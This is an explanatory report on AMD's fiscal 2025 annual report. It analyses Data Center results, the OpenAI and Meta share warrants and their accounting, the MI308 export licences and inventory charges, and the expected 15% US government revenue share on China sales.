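# AMD's annual report for fiscal 2025: the OpenAI warrant, MI308 export licences and the 15% revenue share

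## What the filing is and what it shows about AMD's AI chip sales

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a semiconductor company in Santa Clara, California, designs processors for servers, personal computers, game consoles and industrial equipment. It also sells graphics processing units (GPUs) under the name Instinct, which data centers use to train and run AI models. Because its shares trade in the United States, AMD must file an audited annual report (Form 10-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets.

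AMD's 10-K for the year ended 27 December 2025 covers three unusual arrangements. AMD gave OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a warrant (a right to buy newly issued shares at a fixed price) for up to 160 million shares at one cent each. AMD also obtained US licences to sell the MI308, one of its Instinct AI chips, to customers in China. US officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from those sales. All three arrangements concern AI chips, so their importance depends partly on the size of AMD's AI chip business, which the 10-K only partly discloses.

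### What a 10-K contains

The SEC prescribes the order of items in a 10-K. AMD's *Form 10-K* opens with a description of the business and continues with 28 pages of risk factors, where the company lists what could materially harm it. Management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), where the company explains why its results changed, takes up ten pages from page 47. The financial statements and their notes run from page 58 to page 94, and the last part is mostly exhibits.

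An outside accounting firm audits the financial statements and their notes, and gives an opinion on the company's internal controls over financial reporting. It reads the rest of the document for conflicts with the statements but gives no opinion on it, so the business description, the risk factors and the MD&A are management's own account. The revenue and profit of the Data Center segment, which includes Instinct AI chips, appear in a note to the audited statements, but AMD's reasons for the growth appear in the unaudited MD&A.

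AMD filed the 10-K on 4 February 2026 and amended it the same day, according to Equibles, a website that lists companies' SEC filings. The only reason given in the explanatory note to the amendment, AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026), is that AMD had swapped two growth rates in the passage on PC processors. Unit shipments rose 15% and the average selling price rose 31%, but the original reversed the two figures. The error affected no dollar figure, because the rates combine to the 51% growth in PC-chip revenue that AMD reported in either order (1.15 × 1.31 is about 1.51). But it misattributed the growth, most of which came from higher prices rather than higher volume. The amendment reprints the whole MD&A with that sentence corrected and leaves the rest of the 10-K unchanged, including everything about Instinct, OpenAI and China.

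### The year's results

AMD's revenue rose 34% in 2025, to $34,639 million. The table shows the segment figures from the MD&A. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of making the products and running the business, before interest and tax.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center revenue | 12,579 | 16,635 | +32% |
| Client and Gaming revenue | 9,649 | 14,550 | +51% |
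| Embedded revenue | 3,557 | 3,454 | −3% |
| **Total revenue** | **25,785** | **34,639** | **+34%** |
| Data Center operating income | 3,482 | 3,603 | +3% |
| Client and Gaming operating income | 1,187 | 2,855 | +141% |
| Embedded operating income | 1,421 | 1,243 | −13% |
| Costs outside the segments | −4,190 | −4,007 | |
| **Total operating income** | **1,900** | **3,694** | **+94%** |

Data Center was AMD's largest segment, with 48% of revenue, but it contributed little to the growth in operating income. Its revenue rose by $4,056 million, while its operating income rose by only $121 million. Its operating margin fell from about 28% in 2024 to about 22% in 2025. Most of the growth in AMD's operating income came from Client and Gaming, the segment for PC and console chips.

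AMD attributes the small rise in Data Center profit to higher revenue, partly offset by a higher cost of sales, higher operating expenses, and about $440 million of net charges on MI308 inventory after the US government restricted exports of the chip. AMD quantifies only the charges. Adding them back gives an operating income of about $4,043 million, 16% above 2024, but revenue grew twice as fast. Export controls therefore explain a good part of the weak profit growth, and the rest must come from ordinary costs. The segment table combines the costs of making and developing chips in one line, so they can't be separated. The company-wide figures suggest that development was a large part. AMD's research and development spending rose 25%, to $8.1 billion, mainly because of hiring for its AI strategy, according to the MD&A.

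These figures follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US rules. AMD (2026) also published non-GAAP figures alongside them when it announced the year's results on 3 February, the day before it filed the 10-K. The non-GAAP figures leave out items that AMD does not consider indicative of its core operating performance. The largest are the gradual write-down of intangible assets from acquisitions ($2,254 million in 2025) and stock-based pay ($1,638 million). AMD includes a table, marked unaudited, that reconciles the two sets.

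AMD's operating income for 2025 was $3,694 million under GAAP and $7,768 million on its non-GAAP basis, which excludes certain items. Earnings per share were $2.65 under GAAP and $4.17 on the non-GAAP basis. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, rose from 49% to 50% under GAAP but fell from 53% to 52% on the non-GAAP basis. One adjustment lowered non-GAAP net income by removing an $853 million tax benefit. Both sets of figures include the MI308 charges.

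Like the non-GAAP figures, segment operating income leaves out stock-based pay and the write-down of acquired intangibles, even though it appears in an audited note. AMD books those costs in a separate category, shown in the table as "costs outside the segments". Data Center's $3,603 million is therefore its profit before deducting the stock that AMD pays its chip designers. The three segments together earned $7,701 million, more than twice the company's operating income.

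### How much of this was Instinct

AMD's Data Center segment includes Instinct GPUs, EPYC server processors (which are general-purpose chips, not AI accelerators), networking products and programmable chips. The segment results in the Form 10-K give one revenue figure for all of them. In the MD&A, AMD attributes the segment's growth to strong demand for EPYC processors and Instinct GPUs, and in the overview it names the MI350 series, the Instinct generation it launched in 2025. It does not say there how much of the growth came from EPYC and how much from Instinct.

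US accounting rules allow this. A company reports the segments that its chief executive uses to judge performance, and AMD's chief executive reviews Data Center as a unit. The rules also allow more detail, so AMD could give a separate revenue figure for Instinct, as it does for its client and gaming businesses. Neither of those businesses qualifies as a segment of its own, according to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026.

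When AMD announced its 2024 results in February 2025, chief executive Lisa Su said Instinct revenue for that year was more than $5 billion, or about 40% of the Data Center segment. A year later, AMD gave no matching total in either the results release or the executives' prepared remarks on the call with analysts. According to AllMind AI's transcript, *Q4 2025 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call*, Su said Instinct revenue had reached a record in the fourth quarter as shipments of the MI350 series increased. The only dollar amount given for an Instinct product was about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in that quarter.

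It is still possible to estimate a rough ceiling of about $9 billion for Instinct's 2025 revenue, by assuming that it brought in $5 billion in 2024 and accounted for all of the segment's growth in 2025. The true figure was presumably lower because AMD credits EPYC with part of that growth, though the $5 billion for 2024 is only a minimum. Any more exact figure is an outside estimate, not AMD's.

The same caution applies to forecasts. On the February call Su said that AMD was well positioned to increase its AI business to "tens of billions" of dollars in annual revenue in 2027, and to expand Data Center revenue by more than 60% a year over the next three to five years. Aaron Rakers, an analyst at Wells Fargo, said that Wall Street expected AI revenue in the high $20 billions for 2027, and that Su had seemed to endorse this at an investor event in November 2025. Su replied by repeating "tens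 of billions", which could mean $20 billion or $60 billion, so the narrower figure should be attributed to analysts rather than to AMD.

### Customers

No customer accounted for 10% or more of AMD's revenue in 2025, the level at which US accounting rules require a company to disclose that a customer is that large. For AMD, the threshold was about $3.5 billion, counting everything a customer bought, including server processors as well as GPUs. Sales could still be concentrated among a few customers, and AMD says in the 10-K's forward-looking statements that it expects a small number of customers to continue to account for a substantial part of its revenue.

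The 2025 figure is also a poor guide to later years, because it predates deliveries on the largest orders. The agreement AMD signed with OpenAI in October 2025 covers 6 gigawatts of GPUs (the industry measures such orders by the electric power the equipment draws). The first gigawatt uses the MI450 series, which was not yet on sale when the fiscal year ended. In its August 2026 results release, AMD (2026) also listed a partnership with the AI developer Anthropic for up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 chips. One buyer on that scale could plausibly pass the 10% line.

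### Data Center sales in 2026

In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, the Data Center segment took in about $21 billion, more than in all of 2025.

| Quarter | Data Center revenue | Change on a year earlier | Share of AMD's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $5.4 billion | +39% | 52% |
| First quarter 2026 | $5.8 billion | +57% | 56% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $6.7 billion | +107% | 58% |
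| Third quarter 2026 | $8.5 billion | +97% | 64% |

The 107% growth in the second quarter somewhat overstates the acceleration because the comparison is with a weak quarter. It implies revenue of about $3.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025, down from $3.7 billion the quarter before. AMD recorded its charges for the new MI308 restrictions in that weak quarter. But a low base doesn't explain the quarter-to-quarter growth in 2026, which increased from 16% in the second quarter to 27% in the third.

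Profit also recovered from the squeeze visible in the 10-K. The segment's operating income was $1,599 million in the first quarter, up from $932 million a year earlier, according to the Form 10-Q. In the third quarter it was $2,882 million, up 168%, according to *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Third-quarter operating income was about 34% of sales, compared with 22% for 2025 as a whole.

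AMD still reports Instinct and EPYC together. Both product lines had record revenue in the third quarter, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports that Su said on the November call that server sales to cloud companies and to other enterprises had both more than doubled. If server processors grew by more than 100% and the whole segment by 97%, then the rest of the segment, which is chiefly Instinct, grew more slowly than server processors. Su linked some of the server demand to AI as well, since cloud providers were adding EPYC servers to run AI agents.

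The balance may already be shifting. AMD began shipping the MI455X, part of the MI450 series, in volume during the third quarter, and Kovar lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle among the first customers. AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, 27% more than in the third, and Su expects data center chips to bring in about 80% of the company's revenue in 2027. Many of the new GPUs reach customers inside Helios, a complete server rack that combines Instinct GPUs with EPYC processors and AMD's own networking chips. As more of them sell that way, Instinct revenue will be harder to separate from the rest, even if AMD decides to publish a figure.

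## How the OpenAI warrant works and how it is accounted for

In return for OpenAI's agreement to deploy 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs over several product generations, AMD issued it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The warrant is in effect a rebate paid in stock, which OpenAI receives only if it buys the chips. Exercising the full warrant would cost OpenAI $1.6 million, for shares worth about $37.9 billion at AMD's price of $236.73 on 30 January 2026.

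### The conditions

OpenAI earns the shares in blocks, called tranches, by buying GPUs. AMD says in a note to the 10-K's financial statements that purchases by OpenAI's affiliates count, as do indirect purchases through third parties. Counting indirect purchases matters because AI developers often run their models on chips that a cloud company owns. The first tranche vests with the first gigawatt and the last only at 6 gigawatts, according to the Form 8-K (a notice of a major event between regular reports) that AMD filed in October 2025.

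Vesting depends on AMD's share price as well as chip purchases. The price targets rise to $600 for the last tranche, and the note lists "stock performance" as a further requirement without defining it. After a tranche vests, OpenAI must still meet technical and commercial conditions before exercising it, which the note doesn't specify either. The warrant expires on 5 October 2030, so OpenAI has five years to earn and use it.

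These terms protect AMD's shareholders from giving away stock for chips that OpenAI never buys. But they do not cap the stock's value, and the rebate grows as AMD's share price rises.

### Why the 10-K shows no cost for 2025

AMD states that none of the warrant shares had met the vesting or exercise conditions by 27 December 2025, and that issuing the warrant had no impact on the year's financial statements. The earnings-per-share calculation also excludes the warrant. AMD's diluted share count, which includes shares it may have to issue, is only 12 million higher than its basic count, and all of those shares come from employee equity plans.

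In the note's one sentence of accounting policy, AMD says it will treat the warrant shares as a liability until "certain conditions for equity classification" are met. The note doesn't name those conditions or explain where the cost will appear. The 10-K's risk factor on share-price volatility doesn't mention the warrant.

Under US accounting rules, AMD records the warrant's cost as it delivers the chips, so the lack of vesting can't be the whole reason for the zero. In the third quarter of 2026, after it had started shipping the chips, AMD recorded a charge of more than $1 billion for this warrant and a similar one, even though no shares had vested.

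### How US rules treat shares given to a customer

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) publishes its accounting rules as numbered topics. Under Topic 606, which covers revenue, a company must treat a payment to a customer as a price cut unless the customer provides a distinct good or service in return, whether the company pays in cash or in shares. A company that sells chips for $100 and gives the buyer $10 of stock for buying them reports $90 of revenue.

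To value the stock, Topic 606 sends companies to Topic 718, which also covers employee stock awards. The seller estimates the award's fair value on the day it grants it, and that value determines the total deduction from revenue. How a condition affects the calculation depends on its type:

- A purchase target is a performance condition. It doesn't lower the estimated value of each share. Instead, the seller counts only the tranches that it thinks the customer will probably earn, and updates that judgement as orders arrive. FASB amended the rules in 2025 to make clear that customers' purchase targets belong in this category.
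- A share-price target is a market condition. The seller builds the chance of missing it into the value of each share at the start, usually with a simulation of future prices. If the share price later falls short, the seller doesn't add the deduction back to revenue.

The seller then spreads the deduction over the sales that earn the award, so it records slightly less revenue on each delivery. The deduction starts with the first delivery, because there is no revenue from these sales before then.

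An award classified as equity keeps its grant-date value. AMD's is classified as a liability for now, so the company has to revalue the portion recorded so far at the end of every quarter. Under Topic 606, those later changes don't affect revenue. They appear elsewhere in the income statement, as a charge when the share price rises and a gain when it falls.

Earnings per share follow a separate rule. Shares that depend on conditions enter the diluted count only once those conditions have been met, or would have been met if the quarter's end were the deadline. Once a customer has satisfied every condition on a one-cent warrant, the shares also enter the basic count, even before the customer exercises it, because the exercise price is too small to matter.

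### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaker grants a customer a warrant to buy 10 million shares at one cent each. The customer earns the shares if it buys $4 billion of chips and the share price reaches a target. The shares trade at $100 on the grant date, but the chipmaker values each warrant share at $80 because the target may be missed. The warrant is therefore worth $800 million, or 20% of the planned purchases.

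In the first quarter of deliveries, the customer takes $1,000 million of chips, 25% of the total, and the chipmaker thinks the customer will probably buy the rest. By the end of the quarter, the value of each warrant share has risen to $120.

| Millions of dollars (invented) | Warrant treated as equity | Warrant treated as a liability |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered, at contract price | 1,000 | 1,000 |
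| Deduction for the warrant (a quarter of 800) | −200 | −200 |
| **Reported revenue** | **800** | **800** |
| Revaluation charge outside revenue | 0 | −100 |

The $100 million charge is the $40 increase in value per share multiplied by 2.5 million shares, the 25% of the award recorded so far. If the value rose to $150 per share in the next quarter and the chipmaker delivered nothing, it would record a further charge of $75 million.

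So far, none of the 10 million warrant shares is included in the share count. If the customer later meets every condition in a year when the chipmaker earns $550 million and has 100 million other shares outstanding, counting the warrant shares for the full year would reduce earnings per share from $5.50 to $5.00.

### How much the warrant could dilute shareholders

AMD had 1,630.4 million shares outstanding on 30 January 2026, according to the cover of its 10-K (AMD, 2026). The full OpenAI warrant covers shares equal to 9.8% of that total. If AMD issued all the warrant shares, OpenAI would own 8.9% of the larger total, and an investor who had held 1% of AMD would hold about 0.91%.

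AMD could offset this dilution by buying back shares. It repurchased 12 million in 2025 for $1.3 billion and had $9.4 billion of buyback authority left at the end of the year. Repurchasing 160 million at the January price would cost about four times that remaining authority.

Dilution doesn't necessarily make existing shareholders worse off, since AMD issues the shares only if it also makes large chip sales. AMD's net income for 2025 was $4,335 million, so about $425 million of extra annual profit would keep earnings per share level after AMD had issued every warrant share. That is a small profit to need from 6 gigawatts of GPUs, though the calculation excludes revaluation charges.

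### What the order backlog reveals about the agreement

AMD also discloses its remaining performance obligations, meaning revenue that customers have contracted for but AMD has not yet earned. At the end of 2025, these totaled $315 million for contracts with an original length of more than a year. The 6-gigawatt OpenAI agreement is worth tens of billions of dollars, so almost none of it can be in that figure.

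This may mean that OpenAI had not firmly committed itself. Optional purchases don't count as obligations, and a framework agreement often leaves binding commitments to later purchase orders. But the figure also excludes contracts expected to last a year or less, so even a firm order can be absent if AMD expects to fill it quickly.

AMD's dealings with Meta are a reason to be cautious about the first reading. In February 2026 Meta made a binding commitment to buy one gigawatt of Instinct GPUs, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). At the end of March AMD reported remaining obligations of $264 million, less than before Meta had signed. AMD had told shareholders that shipments to Meta would start in the second half of 2026, so an exclusion for short contracts could explain why the total didn't rise, though AMD doesn't give a reason. The $315 million therefore doesn't settle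 how firmly OpenAI is bound, and investors can't use this disclosure to measure the agreement.

AMD's unconditional purchase commitments, mainly for wafers, other components, cloud services and software, rose from $12.2 billion in December to $25.7 billion in March. AMD doesn't break these down by customer or product. If OpenAI bought fewer chips than planned, the unearned warrant shares would lapse, but AMD would still have to meet its commitments to suppliers.

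### Meta's warrant and the 2026 charge

Meta's commitment came with its own warrant, also for up to 160 million shares at one cent each. AMD says that the first tranche vests when it has shipped the first gigawatt, and that full vesting requires purchases of 6 gigawatts and a share price of $600. Meta can exercise the warrant until 23 February 2031. It can't transfer the warrant outside its group without AMD's consent, but it can sell the shares it acquires, within specified limits. Only OpenAI's warrant has the additional stock-performance test.

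Together, the OpenAI and Meta warrants cover 320 million shares, equal to 19.6% of AMD's shares outstanding in January 2026. If AMD issued all of them, the two companies would own about 16% of AMD.

AMD's share price rose steeply after it granted warrants to OpenAI and Meta, and had passed $600 by early October (Insider Monkey, *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*). The price rise alone gave neither company any stock, because each still had to reach its purchase milestones. AMD reported that no warrant shares had vested or become exercisable by 26 September (International Business Times, *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion*, 2026).

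AMD recorded a charge of $1,097 million for the two warrants, or 66 cents a share, in that same quarter, as deliveries under the agreements began, according to *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026). Earnings per share were $1.46 under GAAP and $2.09 on AMD's adjusted basis, which excludes this non-cash charge.

Colliander reports that AMD revalues the warrants every quarter and that the result depends mainly on the share price. This matches the liability treatment in the worked example, where revaluations stay outside revenue. The Data Center segment's high operating margin in the quarter suggests that AMD also kept the charge out of the segment's costs.

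If so, the $1,097 million is only part of the accounting cost of the warrants. The grant-date value of the shares earned by each delivery should reduce revenue rather than appear as a charge. AMD's adjusted earnings would still include that reduction.

The figures also show that AMD had not yet included the warrants in its share count. Dividing the $1,097 million charge by 66 cents a share gives about 1.66 billion shares, roughly AMD's ordinary diluted total. If AMD had included all 320 million warrant shares, the charge would have been about 55 cents a share.

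The charges are likely to grow because each delivery that counts towards a milestone adds to the portion of the warrants that AMD has to revalue. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports that AMD expects its AI chips to bring in more revenue than its server processors in the fourth quarter. According to Colliander, chief financial officer Jean Hu told analysts in November that she expected the quarterly revaluations to increase and that AMD would say more during 2027 about when dilution will begin.

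The amount recorded so far is small compared with the value of the shares. International Business Times calculated that the 320 million shares were worth roughly $155 billion at the closing price of about $484 on 3 November. Meta's half would be about $77 billion, while Colliander, citing Reuters, puts its possible purchases at up to $60 billion over five years. At that share price, Meta could receive stock worth more than all the chips it had paid for. This comparison makes Meta's position look better than it is, since Meta must buy the chips first and the price may fall before the shares vest. The increase in value comes at the expense of AMD's other shareholders, and none of it will reduce reported revenue.

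### Is AMD financing its own demand?

Critics of such deals argue that the AI boom has become circular, because the same companies are one another's customers, suppliers and investors. Besides AMD, Colliander's examples are the chip companies Cerebras, which gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and Marvell, which gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares.

The charge doesn't fit the warrant perfectly. AMD lends OpenAI nothing, and OpenAI has to find the money for the first gigawatt before it receives any shares. After that the charge has more force, since OpenAI could sell vested shares and spend the proceeds on more AMD chips. Those chip sales would then depend partly on AMD's share price, which itself depends on investors' expectations of AI sales.

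AMD also invests in its customers. It has agreed to invest in Anthropic, and in October 2026 it committed $1 billion to a share offering by Meta (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta*). That is small beside Meta's purchases of up to $60 billion, so it can't explain much of Meta's demand.

The lease guarantees carry a more direct risk. In the 10-K, AMD disclosed a $4.1 billion guarantee as a subsequent event (one that occurred after the year ended but before AMD filed the report). By the end of March, AMD reported a maximum exposure of the same amount from guarantees on data-center leases of unnamed "commercial partners". The terms run for up to 15 years. If a partner defaults, AMD typically has to pay, and it may receive warrants in return for taking on that risk. AMD records the guarantees as a credit derivative (a contract whose value depends on whether someone else pays their debts)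 and judged the amounts immaterial in the first quarter.

The $4.1 billion is the most AMD could owe, not the amount it expects to pay, and it falls as the partners pay their rent. But the partners are most likely to default if demand for AI computing falls, which would also hurt AMD's chip sales. With the warrants, by contrast, AMD would issue fewer shares if demand fell, because a customer that stops buying earns no more shares.

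AMD defends the OpenAI agreement on commercial grounds. When AMD announced the deal in October 2025, Hu said she expected it to bring tens of billions of dollars in revenue and a large gain in non-GAAP earnings per share. The gain is plausible because a little extra profit would offset the dilution, but non-GAAP earnings exclude the revaluation charges.

Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, thinks the incentives helped with some of the sales but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia, the leading AI chip supplier, mattered more. His view has some support, because Microsoft and Oracle are also early customers for the new chips, and AMD's first-quarter report showed customer warrants only for OpenAI and Meta. AMD has not disclosed how much Microsoft or Oracle bought.

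## MI308 licences, the inventory charge and its partial reversal

AMD made the MI308, a weaker version of its MI300X chip, so that it could sell to customers in China without a US export licence. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the MI308, and AMD recorded about $800 million of charges on chips it could no longer sell. Before the year ended, AMD obtained some licences, resumed shipments and reversed about $360 million of the charges.

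### How the export rules shaped the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules and grants licences, set the relevant limits in October 2023. It scores chips mainly by multiplying their peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers they work on. A data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and lower limits apply to chips with a lot of computing power for their area. The MI300X performs about 1,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 20,900. This is more than four times the limit, so AMD had to remove much of the chip's computing power to make the MI308.

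The 2023 measure does not account for memory, so a chip with a low score can still have large, fast memory, which matters a great deal for running trained AI models. The April 2025 requirement narrowed this gap. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered its China chip, the H20, and any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth.

Both sets of rules depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the chip goes. AMD explains in the 10-K that the April requirement also covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, so a Chinese cloud company can't avoid it by taking delivery in another country. AMD also warns that BIS could require licences for new products that fall below the current thresholds, as it had already done for the MI308 after AMD had built the stock.

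### From the licence requirement to the first shipments

When the licence requirement took effect in April 2025, AMD warned investors of charges of up to about $800 million. In May it estimated that the restriction would reduce its 2025 revenue by about $1.5 billion. It recorded the charges in the second quarter and had no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the third (AMD, 2025).

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that AMD held some licences by early November but still left the MI308 out of its fourth-quarter forecast. According to TrendForce, Su told analysts that the situation was still fluid. AMD began shipping at the end of the fiscal year, and its fourth-quarter MI308 sales to China were about $390 million.

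Those sales recovered roughly a quarter of the revenue that AMD had expected to lose. They made up about 7% of Data Center revenue for the quarter and about 1% of AMD's revenue for the year. In the 10-K, AMD refers only to "some licenses" and "certain China-based customers". It does not disclose the number of licences, the buyers or the quantities they may purchase.

### Why unsold chips became a cost

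A chipmaker normally records a chip's cost as an expense only when it sells the chip. Until then the chip is an asset on the balance sheet, valued at what it cost to make. But the company can't value it at more than it expects to receive from selling it, minus the costs of finishing and selling it. If that amount falls below the chip's cost, the company writes the chip down and adds the difference to its cost of sales.

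AMD had made the MI308 for one market, and after the April requirement it had little prospect of selling its stock there without a licence.

Orders that AMD had placed with suppliers and could not cancel created a similar loss. The chips and components on order weren't yet on AMD's balance sheet, so AMD had no asset to write down. It had to recognise a liability instead, because it was bound to pay for goods it didn't expect to sell. Under its accounting policies, AMD compares both its stock and its non-cancellable orders with expected demand, and fully reserves for whatever it judges obsolete. AMD doesn't say how the $800 million was split between stock and orders.

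The charge pushed AMD into an operating loss of $134 million for the second quarter of 2025. Without it, AMD would have had an operating profit of about $666 million and a gross margin of about 50%, instead of the 40% it reported under GAAP.

The charge also makes AMD's growth a year later look faster. AMD reported that non-GAAP operating income rose 245% in the second quarter of 2026, from $897 million to $3,094 million. Adding the $800 million back to the earlier quarter reduces the increase to about 82%. On the August call, AMD's executives also excluded the charge from year-on-year comparisons unless they said otherwise, according to Statementdog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

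### How the reversal worked

When a company sells inventory that it has already written down, it records the full sale price as revenue but little or no cost. Suppose a chip cost $100 to make and the company wrote it down to zero in June. If it sells the chip for $120 in December, it reports a $100 loss in June and a $120 profit in December. The total profit is $20, the same as without the write-down, but the write-down lowers June's result and raises December's.

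US accounting rules allow a company to reverse an earlier quarter's inventory write-down without selling the inventory, if its value recovers before the fiscal year ends. After that, the lower value becomes the inventory's new cost, and any further benefit has to come from selling it.

AMD recorded about $800 million of charges for the MI308 in the second quarter and reversed about $360 million in the fourth, leaving a net cost of about $440 million for 2025. That cost reduced the year's gross margin by about 1.3 percentage points. If AMD later sells more of the inventory it wrote down, those sales will have unusually high margins.

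### Why AMD gave a second margin figure

AMD reported a non-GAAP gross margin of 57% for the fourth quarter, but said it would have been about 55% without the reversal and the MI308 sales to China. Its usual non-GAAP figures include both, so it published an extra reconciliation that removes $430 million from gross profit. Reaching 55% also requires removing the sales from revenue. The middle row of the table is calculated from AMD's figures.

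| Fourth quarter of 2025, millions of dollars | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-GAAP, as reported | 10,270 | 5,855 | 57.0% |
| Without the $360 million reversal | 10,270 | 5,495 | 53.5% |
| Without the reversal or the MI308 sales | 9,880 | 5,425 | 54.9% |

The reversal raised the margin by about 3.5 points, while the MI308 sales, counted at their cost before the reversal, lowered it by about 1.4 points. The 55% figure better reflects the margin on AMD's other business and is close to the 54.5% that AMD forecast in November, when it expected no MI308 sales.

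These figures are all approximate, so they allow only a rough estimate of the profit on each dollar of MI308 sales. The $430 million adjustment minus the $360 million reversal leaves $70 million in costs, or about 18% of the $390 million in sales. If AMD rounded each figure to the nearest $10 million, the $70 million could be anything from $60 million to $80 million. These costs may also include more than the cost of making the chips.

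The reversal also appears to have covered more than the chips AMD sold. Those chips could have added at most $390 million to gross profit, even if they had cost AMD nothing, but the adjustment is $430 million. Some of the reversal therefore probably relates to supplier orders or to stock that AMD expected to sell later. AMD gives no breakdown, so readers cannot work out the profit on the chips or how much written-down stock was left at the end of the year.

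### What the auditor examined

AMD's auditor, Ernst & Young, named inventory valuation as the only critical audit matter in its report on the 2025 accounts. Auditors use this label for matters that concern a material part of the accounts, required especially difficult judgement, and were raised, or had to be raised, with the board's audit committee. AMD valued its inventory at $7,920 million after write-downs at year-end, a figure that depends on management's forecasts of demand.

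Ernst & Young tested AMD's controls over those forecasts and compared the stock on hand with past and expected sales. It also checked how accurate earlier forecasts had been and how much the result would change if demand differed from AMD's assumptions.

Ernst & Young states that the label doesn't alter its favourable opinion on the accounts. The label doesn't mean that the auditor found an error or disagreed with AMD, and it isn't a separate endorsement of the MI308 figures. The description covers AMD's whole inventory and doesn't mention the MI308 or export licences. It lists competition, customer requirements and product life cycles as the main influences on demand, whereas the value of the MI308 stock depended mostly on a government decision.

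### Sales and licences in 2026

AMD says in its 10-K that further MI308 sales depend on customer demand, China's import rules and its own ability to obtain US licences. A licence is of little use if Chinese customs turns the chips away or customers prefer a domestic alternative. AMD says US export controls make customers more likely to choose domestic chips, because the controls help Chinese competitors develop and sell their own.

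AMD forecast about $100 million of MI308 sales to China for the first quarter of 2026, roughly 25% of the previous quarter's total. It didn't publish the actual figure in its later results releases. On the May call, Hu said first-quarter revenue from China "is not material", according to MarketBeat. Sales of $100 million would have been 1% of AMD's revenue, so her remark doesn't show whether AMD met its forecast.

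Lower sales to China still caused total Instinct sales to slip from the previous quarter, though they grew 38% on the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD posts record first quarter results*. Su attributed the decline to a "China transition", a phrase too vague to show which of the three conditions was holding sales back. AMD's August forecast for the third quarter no longer included a separate amount for the MI308.

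In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for a class of more powerful chips and began to review applications case by case. The new policy covers chips that score below 21,000 on the 2023 measure and fall below a memory bandwidth limit. AMD's MI325, which has about the same computing power as the MI300X but more memory, just qualifies.

AMD disclosed in its first-quarter 10-Q that the US government granted it some licences in February to ship the MI325 to certain customers in China. The licences require the chips to pass through the United States for inspection first. Because AMD's manufacturer, TSMC, is based in Taiwan, this means importing the chips into the US, where AMD says they will incur a 25% tariff.

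China's position was less clear. In August 2025 Chinese authorities urged domestic companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, but AMD's fourth-quarter sales show that China did not block the MI308 entirely. In its first-quarter 10-Q, AMD said it did not yet know whether China would allow any imports of the MI325.

If China refused the chips, AMD would probably lose less on inventory than it did under the 2025 restriction, because it also sells the MI325 outside China and could offer unsold chips to other customers. But AMD must pay the tariff when the chips enter the United States, before they reach Chinese customs. Unless it can confirm Chinese import clearance first, it risks paying the tariff on chips that China then turns away.

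## The 15% revenue share and AMD's other China risks

In August 2025, US officials "expressed an expectation" that the government would receive 15% of the revenue from AMD's licensed MI308 sales to China, according to the 10-K's risk factor on export rules. The government had not published a regulation setting such a requirement. AMD warns that any request for a percentage of revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that don't face the same demand.

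AMD repeats the first two points in the MD&A but leaves out the warning. It doesn't say in either place whether it agreed to pay, whether its licences are conditional on payment, or who might sue. For example, a shareholder could object to AMD paying money it doesn't legally owe, or the government could try to collect. The competitive harm is clearer, because Nvidia faced the same expectation but a Chinese chipmaker selling at home did not. AMD would therefore have to charge more than its Chinese rivals or accept a lower margin.

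### How the arrangement arose

In July 2025, three months after the licence requirement took effect, the US government told Nvidia and AMD that it would move ahead with their applications to sell the H20 and the MI308 in China. On 10 August the Financial Times reported that both companies had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from those sales in return for the licences. President Trump confirmed the arrangement the next day, saying he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% and settled for 15%.

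On 12 August, after the revenue share was announced, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out its legality and mechanics. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15% or more of its H20 revenue, but that no regulation required it to pay. The passage in AMD's annual report closely follows Nvidia's disclosure, including the warning about litigation and competitors.

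Su was more direct than the 10-K, saying at a conference in December 2025 that AMD had licences for some MI308 shipments and was prepared to pay the 15%. Her remark does not show that AMD had paid it.

### Whether AMD recorded a payment

A 15% share of the roughly $390 million of fourth-quarter MI308 sales in AMD's results release would be $58.5 million, or about 1.6% of AMD's operating income for 2025. AMD has not reported such a payment. If AMD had made the $1.5 billion of sales that it expected to lose in 2025, the share would have been $225 million.

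The government's 15% share would come out of revenue rather than profit, so it would take more than 15% of the gross profit on each chip. AMD doesn't disclose the MI308's normal margin, but its company-wide gross margin was 50%. At that margin, a $15 payment on a $100 chip would take 30% of the $50 gross profit.

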